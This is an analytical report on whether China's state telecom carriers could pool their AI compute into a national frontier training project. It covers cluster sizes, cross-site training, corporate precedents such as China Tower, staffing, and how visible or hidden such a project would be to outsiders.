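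The trials had ample bandwidth. The 500-kilometre trial used 3.2 terabits a second to connect only 1,024 GPUs, an eighth of the number of cards China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview. In the Tianjin trial, losing one 800-gigabit channel cut computing efficiency by over 40%, and a fibre interruption lasting more than a tenth of a second could stop the training. China Telecom's solution is backup routes that take over within 50 milliseconds.

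China Unicom's results are probably a better guide to a real pooled run because they include both long distances and different chips. The loss rose from 10% to 15% with a model ten times as large. It might be higher still for a trillion-parameter model, though two results are too few to show a trend.

China Telecom has six clusters of Chinese chips in the 10,000-card class, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026), but it trained Xing on just one. The trials show that its engineers can join sites, but the company apparently doesn't yet think this is worth the effort for an important model.

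### Mixing chips from different makers

Cards from different makers are hard to use together in one training run, even when they are in the same building. Xinhua reports that China Unicom's Sanjiangyuan campus in Qinghai has more than 10,000 Chinese cards from seven makers. Split equally, that would be only about 1,500 cards per maker. A site like this can be much worse at training a large model than a single-maker cluster of the same size.

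If half the cards in a training run are twice as fast as the other half and every card gets the same amount of work, the fast ones sit idle half the time and the cluster does only two-thirds of the work it could. Engineers can give the faster cards more work, but they also have to balance memory and communication, and make sure the different chips produce similar enough results for the same calculations.

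China Mobile has used this kind of uneven division to train across chips from five makers. According to China Electronics News, it reported a speed-up ratio of 94.5%, but not the number of cards or the size of the model. A 5.5% loss would be acceptable for a national project, but months of adapting software for five kinds of chip might not be, especially if the project could wait for a cluster with only one kind.

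### Using one cluster

A cluster of 10,000 cards avoids the problem of distance. If each card peaks at 500 to 1,000 trillion operations a second, the cluster could do 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at an MFU of 35%. That is roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would be enough to train a useful model, but far too little for a frontier run in 2027.

China Mobile's Hohhot site has about 20,000 cards. An executive there told Xinhua that the cluster keeps over 90% of the ideal speed-up as it grows, and that its longest uninterrupted training run lasted 22 days. TeleChat2's record is 12 days, but even at 22 days, a 100-day run would have to restart at least four times. Hohhot's chips also come from several makers, so a single run might not be able to use all 20,000.

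Joining clusters would make failures more frequent. On TeleChat2's cluster, core hardware failed every four days on average. If six similar clusters had to work in lockstep, one of them would fail about every 16 hours. DiLoCo-style methods could also help with this, because the other sites can keep training while one recovers.

The carriers could build a much larger single cluster from their new supernodes. China Mobile's November tender is for 52,160 cards. If the company put them all in one place, they could do 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, at least twice the realistic estimate for pooling its existing fleet. A cluster of this size is plausible, since Meituan has already trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

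The location of the new cards therefore matters as much as their number. China Mobile has 12 regional AI computing centres, and an even split would give each only about 4,300 cards. In November its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, said the company was preparing several "ultra-large-scale" clusters, according to Caixin. This suggests that it will concentrate at least some of the cards. But in September its general manager spoke of both large training centres and a scattered network for answering requests, 每日经济新闻 reported, and that network could take many of the cards.

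### How many cards fit in a gigawatt?

A gigawatt campus could hold about 500,000 cards if each needed two kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. The number depends heavily on the hardware. Hohhot uses 1.15 watts for each watt that reaches its computing equipment, so an equally efficient gigawatt site would have about 870 megawatts for machines. That is enough for about 580,000 cards at 1.5 kilowatts each or 350,000 at 2.5 kilowatts.

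A campus with 500,000 cards, each capable of 500 to 1,000 trillion operations a second, could do 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than the carriers' entire present fleet could do in ideal conditions. But at the price of China Mobile's September order, the cards would cost about 285 billion yuan, almost three times what the company plans to invest in computing in 2027. No carrier is likely to fill a gigawatt campus with its own AI chips by 2028.

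A cluster of 100,000 cards is more realistic. It would need about 200 megawatts and cost 57 billion yuan, and the government's plan for the telecom industry already calls for clusters of that size.

"Gigawatt" can also refer to planned rather than existing capacity. Xinhua counts Sanjiangyuan among China Unicom's gigawatt-scale centres, along with sites in Shanghai, Hohhot and Zhongwei. But in July, Sanjiangyuan had 22,204 standard cabinets, or about 55 megawatts at China Unicom's rating of 2.5 kilowatts each. In September, China Unicom's chairman, Dong Xin, still described gigawatt campuses as something the company would build, Science and Technology Daily reported.

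### Which route could work by 2027 or 2028?

| Route | Cards | Operations in 100 days | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One existing cluster | 10,000 | 1.5–3 × 10²⁵ | Now |
| China Telecom's six large clusters, joined with a 15% loss | 60,000 | 0.8–1.5 × 10²⁶ | Late 2027 |
| One cluster from China Mobile's November order | 52,160 | 0.8–1.6 × 10²⁶ | Second half of 2027 |
| Part of a gigawatt campus | 100,000 | 1.5–3 × 10²⁶ | 2028 |
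| A full gigawatt campus | 500,000 | 0.8–1.5 × 10²⁷ | After 2028 |

A single cluster of new supernodes is the best choice for 2027. It could do about as much work as China Telecom's six clusters together, without needing long-distance links or moving customers off six sites. If China Mobile's November order moves as fast as its September one, the cards could arrive by spring, though a larger order may take longer. Engineers would then need some months to find faults, as they did with Xing's cluster.

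Joining existing sites is a reasonable fallback if chip deliveries are delayed. Two or three large clusters with the same chips, a few hundred kilometres apart, would be much easier to use than a nationwide pool. China Unicom's five planned centres in the Yangtze Delta would be good candidates because they are close to each other and will have almost 600 megawatts together. However, they also depend on new machines.

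By 2028, a carrier could plausibly run 100,000 cards at one of the new campuses. Even running for 100 days, that cluster would supply at most about 60% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4 in 2025. Faster chips or a longer run could close the gap with Grok 4, but American labs will be doing larger training runs by then.

Joining sites could become more attractive once the carriers have a few giant ones. China Mobile has large sites in Hohhot and Zhongwei, about 670 kilometres apart in a straight line. Two clusters of 100,000 cards, one at each site, could exchange updates over China Mobile's own fibre and do almost twice the work of one. They would have nearly 200 times as many cards as China Telecom's trials, so the carriers would need to run much larger tests first.

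## Could the state make the carriers pool their compute and run a frontier project?

The state could almost certainly make the carriers put compute into a joint project. It has got them to hand over their mobile towers, merge and trade networks, and it regularly moves their top executives between companies. But the main transfers of ownership took from just under five months to 15 months, and they happened in public. The carriers' skills are a bigger problem than their obedience, because they have good cluster engineers but no record of leading AI research. A project would be more likely to work if they supplied a new cluster and a private lab supplied the researchers than if they ran it alone.

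### How the towers changed hands

The closest precedent is China Tower, a company the three carriers founded on 15 July 2014 to own the towers that hold their antennas. It acquired their existing towers on 31 October 2015 and had about 2.15 million towers ten years later, according to Inside Towers' *China Tower to Transform Telecom Towers Into “AI-Ready” Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

Accounts differ on the state's role in creating China Tower. The State Council's General Office approved the plan, and SASAC and MIIT led it, according to TowerXchange's *China’s independent towercos fight for legitimacy and a fair competitive market*. China Tower's company profile says the State Council pushed for the company's creation. But China Telecom (2017) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that no law required the deal and that it had joined mainly for commercial reasons, not at its controlling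 shareholder's request.

Both versions could be literally true. Officials can tell a state company's chairman what they expect without issuing a regulation, and the board can then find good business reasons to agree. Caixin's *Cell-Tower Operator Heads for Biggest IPO of Year* (2018) describes this kind of ministerial direction as common in industries with a few big state companies. China Telecom also told the American regulator that it could have refused, but would then have had to build 4G towers alone while its two rivals shared theirs.

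The carriers and China Tower jointly hired an appraiser, who valued the towers at their replacement cost minus wear because there was no comparable Chinese sale and the towers earned no separate income to base a value on. China Tower's *Agreement on Purchase of Existing Telecommunications Towers and Related Assets* (2015) gives an appraised value of 213.9 billion yuan for the listed companies' towers. After depreciation and other adjustments, the final price was 187.5 billion yuan. China Tower bought another 16 billion yuan of assets from the unlisted parents and their other subsidiaries, according to its 2018 prospectus.

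China Tower paid much of the price in new shares and the rest later in cash. China Mobile's *Corporate Actions* puts the cash due to its listed arm at 57.6 billion yuan. China Tower paid 5 billion of this in February 2016 and had until the end of 2017 to pay the remainder, with interest. China Mobile's parent then agreed to wait another year for its own 13 billion. The state therefore reorganised assets worth about 200 billion yuan with little new money. The main outside investor, the SASAC-owned China Reform Holdings, put in less than 8 billion.

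The carriers complied, but not eagerly. TowerXchange's *China Tower Company absorbs 1mn towers* reports that they were cautious about giving up their towers. Pinsent Masons (2014) gave the original handover date as 31 August 2015, which the carriers missed by two months. They transferred the towers before agreeing on the rent, which they did not settle until July 2016.

The same approach would suit AI chips less well. A card that loses its value evenly over five years would lose a quarter of it in the 15 months between China Tower's founding and the transfer. Sharing chips would also save less money, because two customers can't both use the full speed of one chip. Three carriers, by contrast, can hang antennas on one tower. Under the 2016 pricing agreement, each then gets at least 30% off the base rent, and China Tower still collects about twice the rent it would get from a single tenant.

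Part of the tower agreement would work well for compute, though. The carriers promised that from 1 January 2015 they would, in principle, stop building their own towers. If they made a similar promise about large clusters, new chips would go to a joint company and existing customers would be unaffected.

### A faster merger and a looser partnership

The state moved faster in 2008, when it reorganised the whole telecom industry. On 24 May, three ministries "encouraged" a set of deals that would leave three national carriers of similar strength. China Unicom would merge with China Netcom, a fixed-line company, and China Telecom would buy one of Unicom's two mobile networks. The ministries said they would grant licences for 3G, the next generation of mobile service, only after the restructuring, according to Light Reading's *China Telecom Suspends Trading* (2008). No carrier could risk missing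 out on 3G, so the ministries didn't have to order the deals.

Xinhua's *China Netcom, China Unicom merger completed* (2008) reported that the Unicom–Netcom merger took effect on 15 October, less than five months later. SASAC had told the companies' unlisted parents on 26 May that it might merge them too, and China Unicom expected that merger in early January 2009.

China Telecom and China Unicom chose a looser arrangement for 5G. On 9 September 2019, they agreed to build a single network of base stations and share their radio frequencies. Each company kept its own customers, brand and core network, the central equipment that manages calls and data. China Unicom would build alone in eight northern provinces and China Telecom in 17 southern ones, according to China Unicom's *Cooperation with China Telecom on 5G Network Co-build Co-share* (2019). By March 2026, they shared over 1.54 million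 5G base stations and had saved $56.5 billion in investment across their shared networks, according to GMT8 Press' *China Telecom's Liu Guiqing* (2026).

| Precedent | What the carriers pooled | Time to take effect | Main reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 restructuring | Whole companies and a mobile network | Under 5 months for the main merger | 3G licences |
| China Tower, 2014–15 | Towers and related equipment | 15 months from founding to transfer | Government direction and cheaper 4G |
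| 5G sharing, 2019 | New base stations and radio frequencies | Agreement covered construction from the start | Lower costs |

The 5G agreement is the best model for compute because it mainly covered equipment that the companies had not yet built. Two carriers could each build one large training cluster and give a joint project time on both, without selling each other anything. To make reluctant companies move as fast, the state would need to offer a reward as attractive as the 3G licences. Priority access to scarce Huawei chips might work, but there is no public sign that officials have offered it.

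All three changes were public. Marbridge Consulting's *Rumor* (2008) described the main mergers and the network sale four months before the ministries announced them. Connectivity Business reported that the carriers disclosed their tower talks before they had a deal, and Unicom announced the 5G agreement on the day it signed.

### Moving the people in charge

The state controls the carriers most directly through their leaders' careers. Caixin's *China Mobile Names China Unicom Chief as New Chairman* (2025) reported that Chen Zhongyue moved from chairman of China Unicom to chairman and Party chief of China Mobile on 28 October 2025. Chen had also been a deputy general manager of China Telecom, so has held senior posts at all three carriers. Chen's predecessor at China Mobile, Yang Jie, had come from the top job at China Telecom in 2019.

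Such moves are common. Caixin's *China Telecom Chairman Resigns to Take Reins at China Mobile* (2019) describes them as part of Beijing's strategy of regularly moving senior executives. *Executives Swap Places at China's State Telecom Carriers, Sources Say* (Tang, 2020) reports that the two companies also swapped deputies in January 2020. China Telecom's president, Liu Guiqing, once ran two of China Unicom's provincial branches, according to China Telecom's appointment notice. Wang Xiaochu, who signed Unicom's announcement of the 5G agreement, had been China Telecom's chairman during the 2008 restructuring.

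Some carrier executives move into government. China Unicom's chairman, Liu Liehong, left in 2023 to run the new national data agency, and China Mobile's chief executive, Dong Xin, became deputy head of the broadcasting regulator, according to Mobile World Live's *China Mobile CEO takes role at media watchdog*. In June 2026, China Mobile's third-ranking leader took a senior post at the Justice Ministry, 财新网 reported.

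An executive who hopes for such a job has good reason to help a national project, even if it benefits a rival carrier. The Party could also put one trusted person in charge of AI at two carriers in turn, or send a deputy from one to the other to make the project work. Neither step would require selling assets.

Rotating executives can also disrupt a frontier project, which would need several years of steady support. Chen led China Unicom for just under two years, and a new chairman might have other priorities. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, has a term that runs until 2029, according to GMT8 Press' *China Telecom Corporation (00728): Ke Ruiwen appointed as Chairman* (2026), but the state can move executives before their terms end.

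### What outside shareholders could stop

Minority shareholders have the most power when a listed company merges or sells something very large. China Unicom and China Netcom's *Joint Announcement* made their 2008 merger conditional on 75% of the votes from Netcom shareholders without a conflicting interest, no more than 10% of the eligible votes against, and approval from Hong Kong's High Court. Netcom's state-owned parent, another state-owned holder and the Spanish operator Telefónica, which together held about 77% of Netcom's shares, promised their votes in advance. The remaining shareholders could still have blocked the deal by casting more than 10% of the eligible votes against it.

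Investors who dislike a deal can also sell. China Mobile's shares fell 8.15% on the first trading day after the 2008 order, and Unicom's fell 14% on 3 June, according to China Economic Review's *Telecom turmoil*. Falling share prices hurt the state as the biggest shareholder, but they did not stop the restructuring.

Outside shareholders had less say in the tower sale. China Telecom's board, including all four independent directors, approved it, while two directors with posts at China Tower abstained. China Telecom treated China Reform Holdings as an independent party under Hong Kong's listing rules, even though SASAC owned it. By the same reasoning, a carrier's deal with a new state-owned AI company might not count as a connected-party deal, the kind that can require a vote by outside shareholders.

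The state could also work through the carriers' unlisted parent companies. Marbridge Consulting (2008) reported that China Telecom's parent bought Unicom's network equipment for 66.2 billion yuan in 2008 and leased it to its listed subsidiary. A parent could buy a training cluster in the same way and lease it to a national project instead. The listed subsidiary would not have to give up any machines, though it might still provide the building, staff and power.

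Paying a fair rent would be affordable. The tower agreement sets the base rent by spreading the construction cost over the tower's life, adding 2% for losses and then maintenance, and marking up the total by 15%. Applied to a card from China Mobile's September order, with a five-year life, this gives:

569,600 yuan ÷ 5 × 1.02 × 1.15 = about 134,000 yuan a year

Maintenance and electricity would be extra. At that rate, all 52,160 cards in China Mobile's November tender would cost about 7 billion yuan a year, or 1.9 billion yuan for a 100-day training run. This is a small sum for a central government, so the legal requirement that state companies trade on a paid basis would be a weak obstacle.

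### Customers and rivals

Existing customers would be harder to deal with than shareholders. When the carriers sold their towers, they transferred most of their third-party contracts to China Tower. If a third party refused the transfer, the carrier kept the contract and passed any gain or loss to China Tower. The carriers also kept using their towers after the sale, so the change of owner caused little disruption.

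A training project on existing clusters would have to displace customers for months. The carriers could move some work to other sites, but they report that more than 90% of their capacity is in use. They could refuse to renew leases, which is slow, or break them and pay compensation. Many of the affected customers would be government bodies and other central enterprises, which could complain to the officials who ordered the project. New clusters avoid this problem if the project reserves them before the carriers lease them to customers.

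A joint project would be harder to run because the carriers compete for the same customers and their interests have often diverged. China Unicom was unenthusiastic about 4G because its 3G network was already fast and paid for, as ChinaFile's *Competitors Try Curbing China Mobile's 4G Urge* describes. China Mobile, the strongest of the three, was not part of the 2019 5G agreement.

Compute is more sensitive to share than towers, because customers buy AI services from the carrier with the best machines but don't choose a carrier for owning a particular tower. If one carrier gave its newest cluster to a joint project while the other two kept theirs, it would lose sales in one of its few fast-growing businesses.

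China Tower's governance suggests how the carriers might handle this. China Mobile got three of the nine board seats, the other two carriers got two each, and China Reform Holdings and the general manager got one each. Ordinary board decisions need a simple majority of the directors, so China Mobile can win with either rival's support but not alone. This arrangement works for setting budgets and rents. A training project also needs someone who can decide within hours whether to restart a failed run or drop an experiment, so the board of a joint AI company would have to leave those decisions to its technical head.

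### Do the carriers have the people?

China Telecom has the strongest known AI team among the carriers. In November 2023 it set up a separate AI company with 3 billion yuan in capital and more than 800 research staff, according to Meta-Guide's *China Telecom's Digital Human Empire from Cloud to Congress*. The company's chief technology officer, Li Xuelong, leads its scientific work and is the public face of TeleAI, the research institute China Telecom unveiled at a Shanghai conference in 2024. Li has also served on the executive committee of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international scientific society.

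Far fewer than 800 people work on any one large model. The TeleChat3 report lists 37 authors, excluding Huawei's staff. A national project would therefore need perhaps a hundred very good scientists rather than thousands, but those are the people private labs most want to keep.

China Telecom's older research institute had almost 2,000 employees in 2022, but only 90 had doctorates, according to its recruitment notice. Many worked on network equipment and technical standards. China Telecom set up a separate AI company, which suggests it didn't expect to build leading models with the institute alone.

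Less is public about China Mobile's Jiutian institute, which develops the models of the same name. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *China Mobile Communications* shows that China Mobile as a whole published 1,061 AI research articles between 2014 and 2024 and ranked 20th among the companies in the observatory's database. The articles averaged about ten citations each. That is a respectable amount of research for a telecom company, but article counts are weak evidence of the ability to train a frontier model.

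### Do state pay limits matter?

SASAC controls each central enterprise's total wage bill and ties it largely to business results. Falling profits at all three carriers could therefore make it hard for them to match a private lab's offers, although the limit applies only to total pay and a frontier team is tiny by a carrier's standards. Paying 100 researchers 5 million yuan each would cost 500 million yuan a year, or about 700 yuan for each of the more than 700,000 people who can use China Telecom's internal assistant.

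The tighter limit is probably social. A state company may struggle to justify paying a 30-year-old researcher several times as much as its chairman, who is also a senior official. Private labs can also offer shares that may become very valuable.

SASAC seems to know that ordinary hiring rules are a problem. Geopolitechs reported that in an October 2024 speech, Zhang Yuzhuo, its head at the time, urged central enterprises to recruit leading and young AI researchers flexibly, break with convention, and be tolerant and patient with them. His request suggests that companies weren't already doing enough of this. But the speech doesn't show how many people the carriers have failed to hire, or how many have left for private labs.

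Researchers in the industry do change jobs. In July 2025, 41.1% of staff at China's top AI companies had marked themselves as open to new jobs on the recruitment platform Maimai (Li, 2025, *AI talent mobility seen in high gear*). A well-funded state project could recruit some of them, but it could lose people just as easily if the work became bureaucratic.

China Telecom's AI company may have more freedom than its parent. In January 2026 it raised outside capital for the first time, from four state-backed investors, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first central enterprise AI unicorn emerges!* (2026). A separate company can often give staff shares more easily than a very large parent can. The deal also makes pooling simpler, because China Mobile or a state fund could buy into the same company instead of setting up a new one.

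### A project run by the carriers

If the state wanted the carriers to run the whole project, it would probably put China Telecom's AI company at the center and let that company use a cluster owned by China Mobile, which is buying the most cards. The Party could appoint the leaders, and SASAC could excuse both carriers from some of their profit targets.

The main advantage is control, because the state would own the machines and the finished model and would not have to bargain with founders or private investors. The carriers' engineers have also recently trained models on thousands of Ascend chips, which many private labs have not done. If the goal were a dependable model for government and industry, these advantages might be enough.

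Pooling the carriers' compute is a poor way to reach the frontier. TeleChat2 took more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3 but performed worse, so giving the same team more machines might not close the gap. The carriers also depend on Huawei's engineers, so even a fully state-owned project would rely on a private company.

Executives running a state project could also become cautious. Large training runs involve expensive failures, and a carrier executive whose next job depends on a good record may prefer the safer option of copying last year's best model. SASAC's promises to tolerate failure would help only if executives believed them.

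### Carriers' machines, a private lab's researchers

Alternatively, a carrier could reserve a new cluster and run it, while researchers from a private lab or a university design and train the model. Huawei would adapt the software, as it does now. The state could pay the rent and set the goals without taking over the lab.

Leasing one carrier cluster to an AI lab would put the best researchers on the largest block of Chinese chips available to them. Labs have reason to agree, since Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July 2026 for lack of compute. The carriers would get a paying customer and could keep their other clusters. The deal would require only a lease and a research contract, which could be finished while the carrier was still installing the chips.

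China Telecom already has small links to research institutions that the state could build on. He Zhongjiang, who runs the carrier's AI company, also has a research post at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to MWC Shanghai's *Zhongjiang He*. In 2025 China Telecom agreed to set up a joint AI laboratory and a training programme with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to PR Newswire's *China Telecom and HKUST Forge Strategic Partnership* (2025). The state could direct academic researchers more easily than a private lab, but few of them have trained a model on tens of thousands of cards.

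The hard part is getting a private lab's full effort. SASAC can't appoint the head of DeepSeek or move that person to another company. A lab might send its second-best team, keep its newest ideas for its own products, or use the project mainly to get cheap compute. Its investors would want to know who owned the model. Officials could pressure a lab that refused, but they would find it easier to make the lab sign an agreement than to make it do good research.

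The state would also have to decide who runs the project. Giving the cluster to one lab would anger the others, and combining researchers from several would force rivals to share methods they now keep from each other. The chosen lab would still have to move its code to Ascend, which could take months if it had trained mainly on Nvidia chips.

These problems are serious, but they are easier to fix than a shortage of research talent. The state could let a lab own the model in return for government access to it, and have several labs compete in a smaller trial for use of the cluster. The carriers' engineers would still matter a great deal, because they and Huawei would have to keep the machines running.

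## Could consolidation happen unnoticed, and how would it differ from ordinary industrial policy?

China could probably hide for several months what a large cluster was training, but it would struggle to hide the construction of a very large new one. The hardest change for outsiders to notice would be a carrier handing an existing cluster to a national project, because the carrier's purchases, buildings and electricity use would all look normal. Another big tender is therefore weak evidence of Beijing's intentions. News that customers had lost their machines, or that rival labs had sent researchers to one team, would be much stronger evidence.

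### What outsiders can see

Tenders give the most detail about new machines, including quantities, winning bidders and often prices. But a tender notice identifies the buyer, not the eventual user. A carrier could publish the same notice whether the cluster will answer chatbot queries or train a secret model.

Stock-exchange filings cover spending, total capacity and revenue. They would probably show a sale of machines to another state company, but they don't list each cluster's customers. Renting 52,160 cards for 100 days on terms like China Tower's would cost a national project about 1.9 billion yuan, more than a third of what China Mobile earned from intelligent computing services in the first half of 2026. But that revenue had already more than doubled in a year, so investors could easily mistake the extra rent for ordinary growth.

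New buildings leave records of land permits, grid connections and energy reviews. Chinese rules generally require an energy review for any project that uses at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, and a 100-megawatt cluster would use that much in about two days. Local governments publish many of these decisions but can leave out sensitive ones. An approval also contains more information about the size of a site than about the chips that will go into it.

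Satellite images can confirm that a site exists. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment on roofs and around buildings, then estimates a site's power use from the number and size of the fans, TechSpot reports. According to the technology news site 404 Media, Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Epoch AI also warns that it can miss obscure sites and that many data centres are smaller than 100 megawatts.

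The carriers' clusters are close to that size. At two kilowatts a card, a 10,000-card cluster draws about 20 megawatts, and all the cards in China Mobile's November order would draw about 104 megawatts. If Epoch AI's method gave 100 megawatts for a site, the actual draw could be from 50 to 200 megawatts, enough for 25,000 to 100,000 cards.

Chinese data centres are easier to locate than their users are to identify. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the corporate-intelligence company Strider and an American think tank, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centres, but satellite images can't show which of them have changed customers.

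Published models are the best evidence of what a cluster has been doing. China Telecom's technical reports state how many Ascend cards trained each of its main models. But a national project could keep its model private, and even ordinary labs may publish less in future. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights (the parameters of a trained model), training data and chip designs. If such controls take effect, a lab's failure to publish will no longer be much evidence that it is working on a national project.

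### What changed when the carriers left New York

The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in all three carriers' shares in January 2021, after the United States banned Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon linked to the Chinese military. The exchange later delisted the shares, and the carriers then stopped filing annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

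Investors lost little financial detail. The carriers still report in Hong Kong. China Telecom listed in Shanghai in August 2021 and China Mobile in January 2022, and China Unicom already had a company listed there. Shanghai's rules require quarterly accounts.

The bigger loss was the ability of a regulator outside Beijing's control to ask questions. In 2017, China Telecom had to tell the SEC whether the state had ordered it to sell its towers. Foreign regulators are now unlikely to get a similar explanation of a deal involving AI clusters.

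This loss is limited because Chinese secrecy law already restricted what the carriers could tell the SEC. Mainland securities rules also let listed companies withhold information that involves state secrets. If Beijing classified a training project, a carrier could legally leave it out of its mainland reports.

### What China could hide

A carrier's unlisted parent could buy the machines directly from Huawei, the most likely supplier. Huawei isn't listed either, so neither company would have to disclose the purchase to a stock exchange. The listed carrier might still have to disclose that it was housing the machines, because Hong Kong's rules cover large deals between a listed company and its parent. However, companies can set annual limits for recurring services such as rent and maintenance, and a vague increase in one of those limits would attract little attention.

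A buyer can also avoid an open tender. China's bidding law exempts projects that involve national security or state secrets and are unsuitable for tender. Chinese buyers often publish a notice naming the supplier for single-source contracts, in which they approach only one supplier, but a classified contract would have no such notice. Analysts who track Huawei's output might notice that some chips had no known buyer, but their estimates are probably too rough to show that 50,000 cards are missing.

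Neither method hides a new building, and a parent company that secretly bought 100,000 cards would still need about 200 megawatts and somewhere to put them. It could house them at one of the gigawatt campuses China Mobile has already announced, where another hall of servers would not look unusual.

Reassigning machines is the hardest change to detect because it requires no purchases or construction. For example, China Telecom could move all the customers off a 10,000-card cluster and give the cluster to a national project.

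- The cards would already be in place, so there would be no tender or delivery.
- Most of them would already have been in use, so the site's electricity use and cooling would hardly change.
- If the project paid normal rent, revenue and reported utilisation would stay about the same.
- The old customers would know that they had lost their machines, but they might not know why.

A 100-day run that began on 1 July would end around 9 October, before the carriers published their third-quarter accounts, which would not identify the customer anyway.

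The national computing network would provide further cover. China began building it in February 2022 to move computing work from east to west (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*), so a job arriving in Inner Mongolia from Beijing would look routine.

A new cluster would be even easier to reassign. China Mobile could buy the cards in an open tender and reserve them for a national project before any customer started using them. Outsiders would see the purchase but not the decision to reserve the cards. A 100-day run on all the cards from China Mobile's November order would supply at least five times the training compute that *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) lists for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese model in a comparison of 2025 models.

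Hiding the people would be harder than hiding the machines. Many members of a frontier team would be well known, and their colleagues would notice if they stopped publishing or changed jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were building an atomic bomb partly because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. Huawei engineers and anyone whose work the project had displaced would also know about it.

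A project can also escape foreign attention without being secret. CSET describes a state-backed attempt in Wuhan to reach AGI by combining large models with agents that learn from their surroundings. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone began working on part of it in May 2021. CSET found that it had attracted little notice outside China, even though its backers had announced it.

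### The supercomputers China stopped entering

China has already made some of its most powerful computers harder to track. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to submit their results. In 2020, China had more machines on the list than any other country. It then built at least two systems capable of more than a billion billion 64-bit operations a second, but did not submit their results.

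Outsiders found out about the machines anyway. In November 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on what it called a new Sunway supercomputer. The team's paper gave the simulation's speed and the number of processor cores, about 42 million. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's founders, has also spoken publicly about the Chinese machines missing from the list.

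China therefore kept official benchmark results out of the ranking but did not hide the computers' existence. Foreign experts know much less about what else the machines do. Similarly, outsiders might know which building houses a national AI project and roughly how many cards it uses, but not what it is training.

The comparison may make AI projects look easier to find than they would be, because the Sunway team wanted scientific credit, while the state could forbid an AI team to publish. But the carriers sell computing to the public and have to advertise what they offer, so they can't make their whole fleet as obscure as a government supercomputer without hurting sales.

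The missing entries also show that secrecy can be defensive. The United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on an export blacklist in April 2021, and many observers think China withheld its supercomputer results partly to avoid more sanctions. If Washington began punishing companies that supplied the carriers, the carriers might stop publishing tender winners even if they had no national project to hide.

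### Does Beijing want a national project?

The most detailed picture of a centralised Chinese effort is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, China falls behind for lack of compute and starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers gradually join a group led by one company. That group uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a huge site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

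Half of China's AI compute in mid-2026 was about 1,090 EFLOPS, almost five times what the three carriers reported together. To assemble a project of that size, the state would also have had to take over machines from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Chips were not going to a single buyer in autumn 2026, since China Mobile and China Telecom were ordering separately and DeepSeek was planning to install 160,000 Ascend cards of its own. The scenario was presented as very uncertain, so a missed date doesn't rule out a later project, but it does count against the idea that a project had already absorbed most of the supply.

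American congressional bodies have drawn more attention to the idea of a race for AGI. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, two members who now lead the commission, discussed the idea with Axios (2025). Because the proposal was for an American project, it shows that the commissioners feared losing a race but is weak evidence that China had a similar project.

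More recent congressional reports cover a wider range of concerns. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights". In a joint report published the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China was using state support to spread models that anyone can download, in order to make other countries dependent on them. A government could pursue this strategy alongside a secret project, but the strategy depends on giving good models away.

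Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, makes the strongest argument that AGI is a central state goal. China's 2017 AI plan already listed general AI as a research subject. Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the frontiers of AI in 2018, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage in the field. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it adopted measures that included pooling compute from several cloud providers. Johnson concludes that the Party treats frontier research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy.

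Part of the disagreement is about translation. Johnson reads 通用人工智能 as AGI, but Luong, an analyst at the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project, notes that Chinese documents use the phrase for broadly capable AI that need not match human intelligence. Some of Johnson's examples fit Luong's reading better. Inner Mongolia's general AI competition, for instance, was about applications, and alongside it the organisers opened a centre for using AI in industry. An institute founded to build agents with human cognitive abilities is much better evidence of interest in AGI.

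Luong thinks China is betting on open models and rapid use across the economy, with factories and robots producing data that improve the next models. She leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacks chips. If the shortage is the reason, Beijing might change course once Huawei can make enough chips.

Other analysts emphasise variety and competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and government priorities. Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) highlights brutal competition between Chinese AI companies. That competition would make a joint project harder because the labs would have to share methods they now use against each other.

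At the other extreme, OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* calls the AI+ policy a "whole-of-society mobilization directive" and expects state companies to comply. The carriers handed over their towers late and reluctantly, which suggests a slower process. The State Council's aim of cheap compute for everyone is also hard to reconcile with reserving compute for one project.

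The carriers' move into AI has a simpler explanation than consolidation. MERICS attributes it to a saturated market for 5G base stations and rising demand for computing. MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati warned that letting each carrier develop its own language models could waste scarce compute. A government determined to pool its chips would probably have stopped that duplication first.

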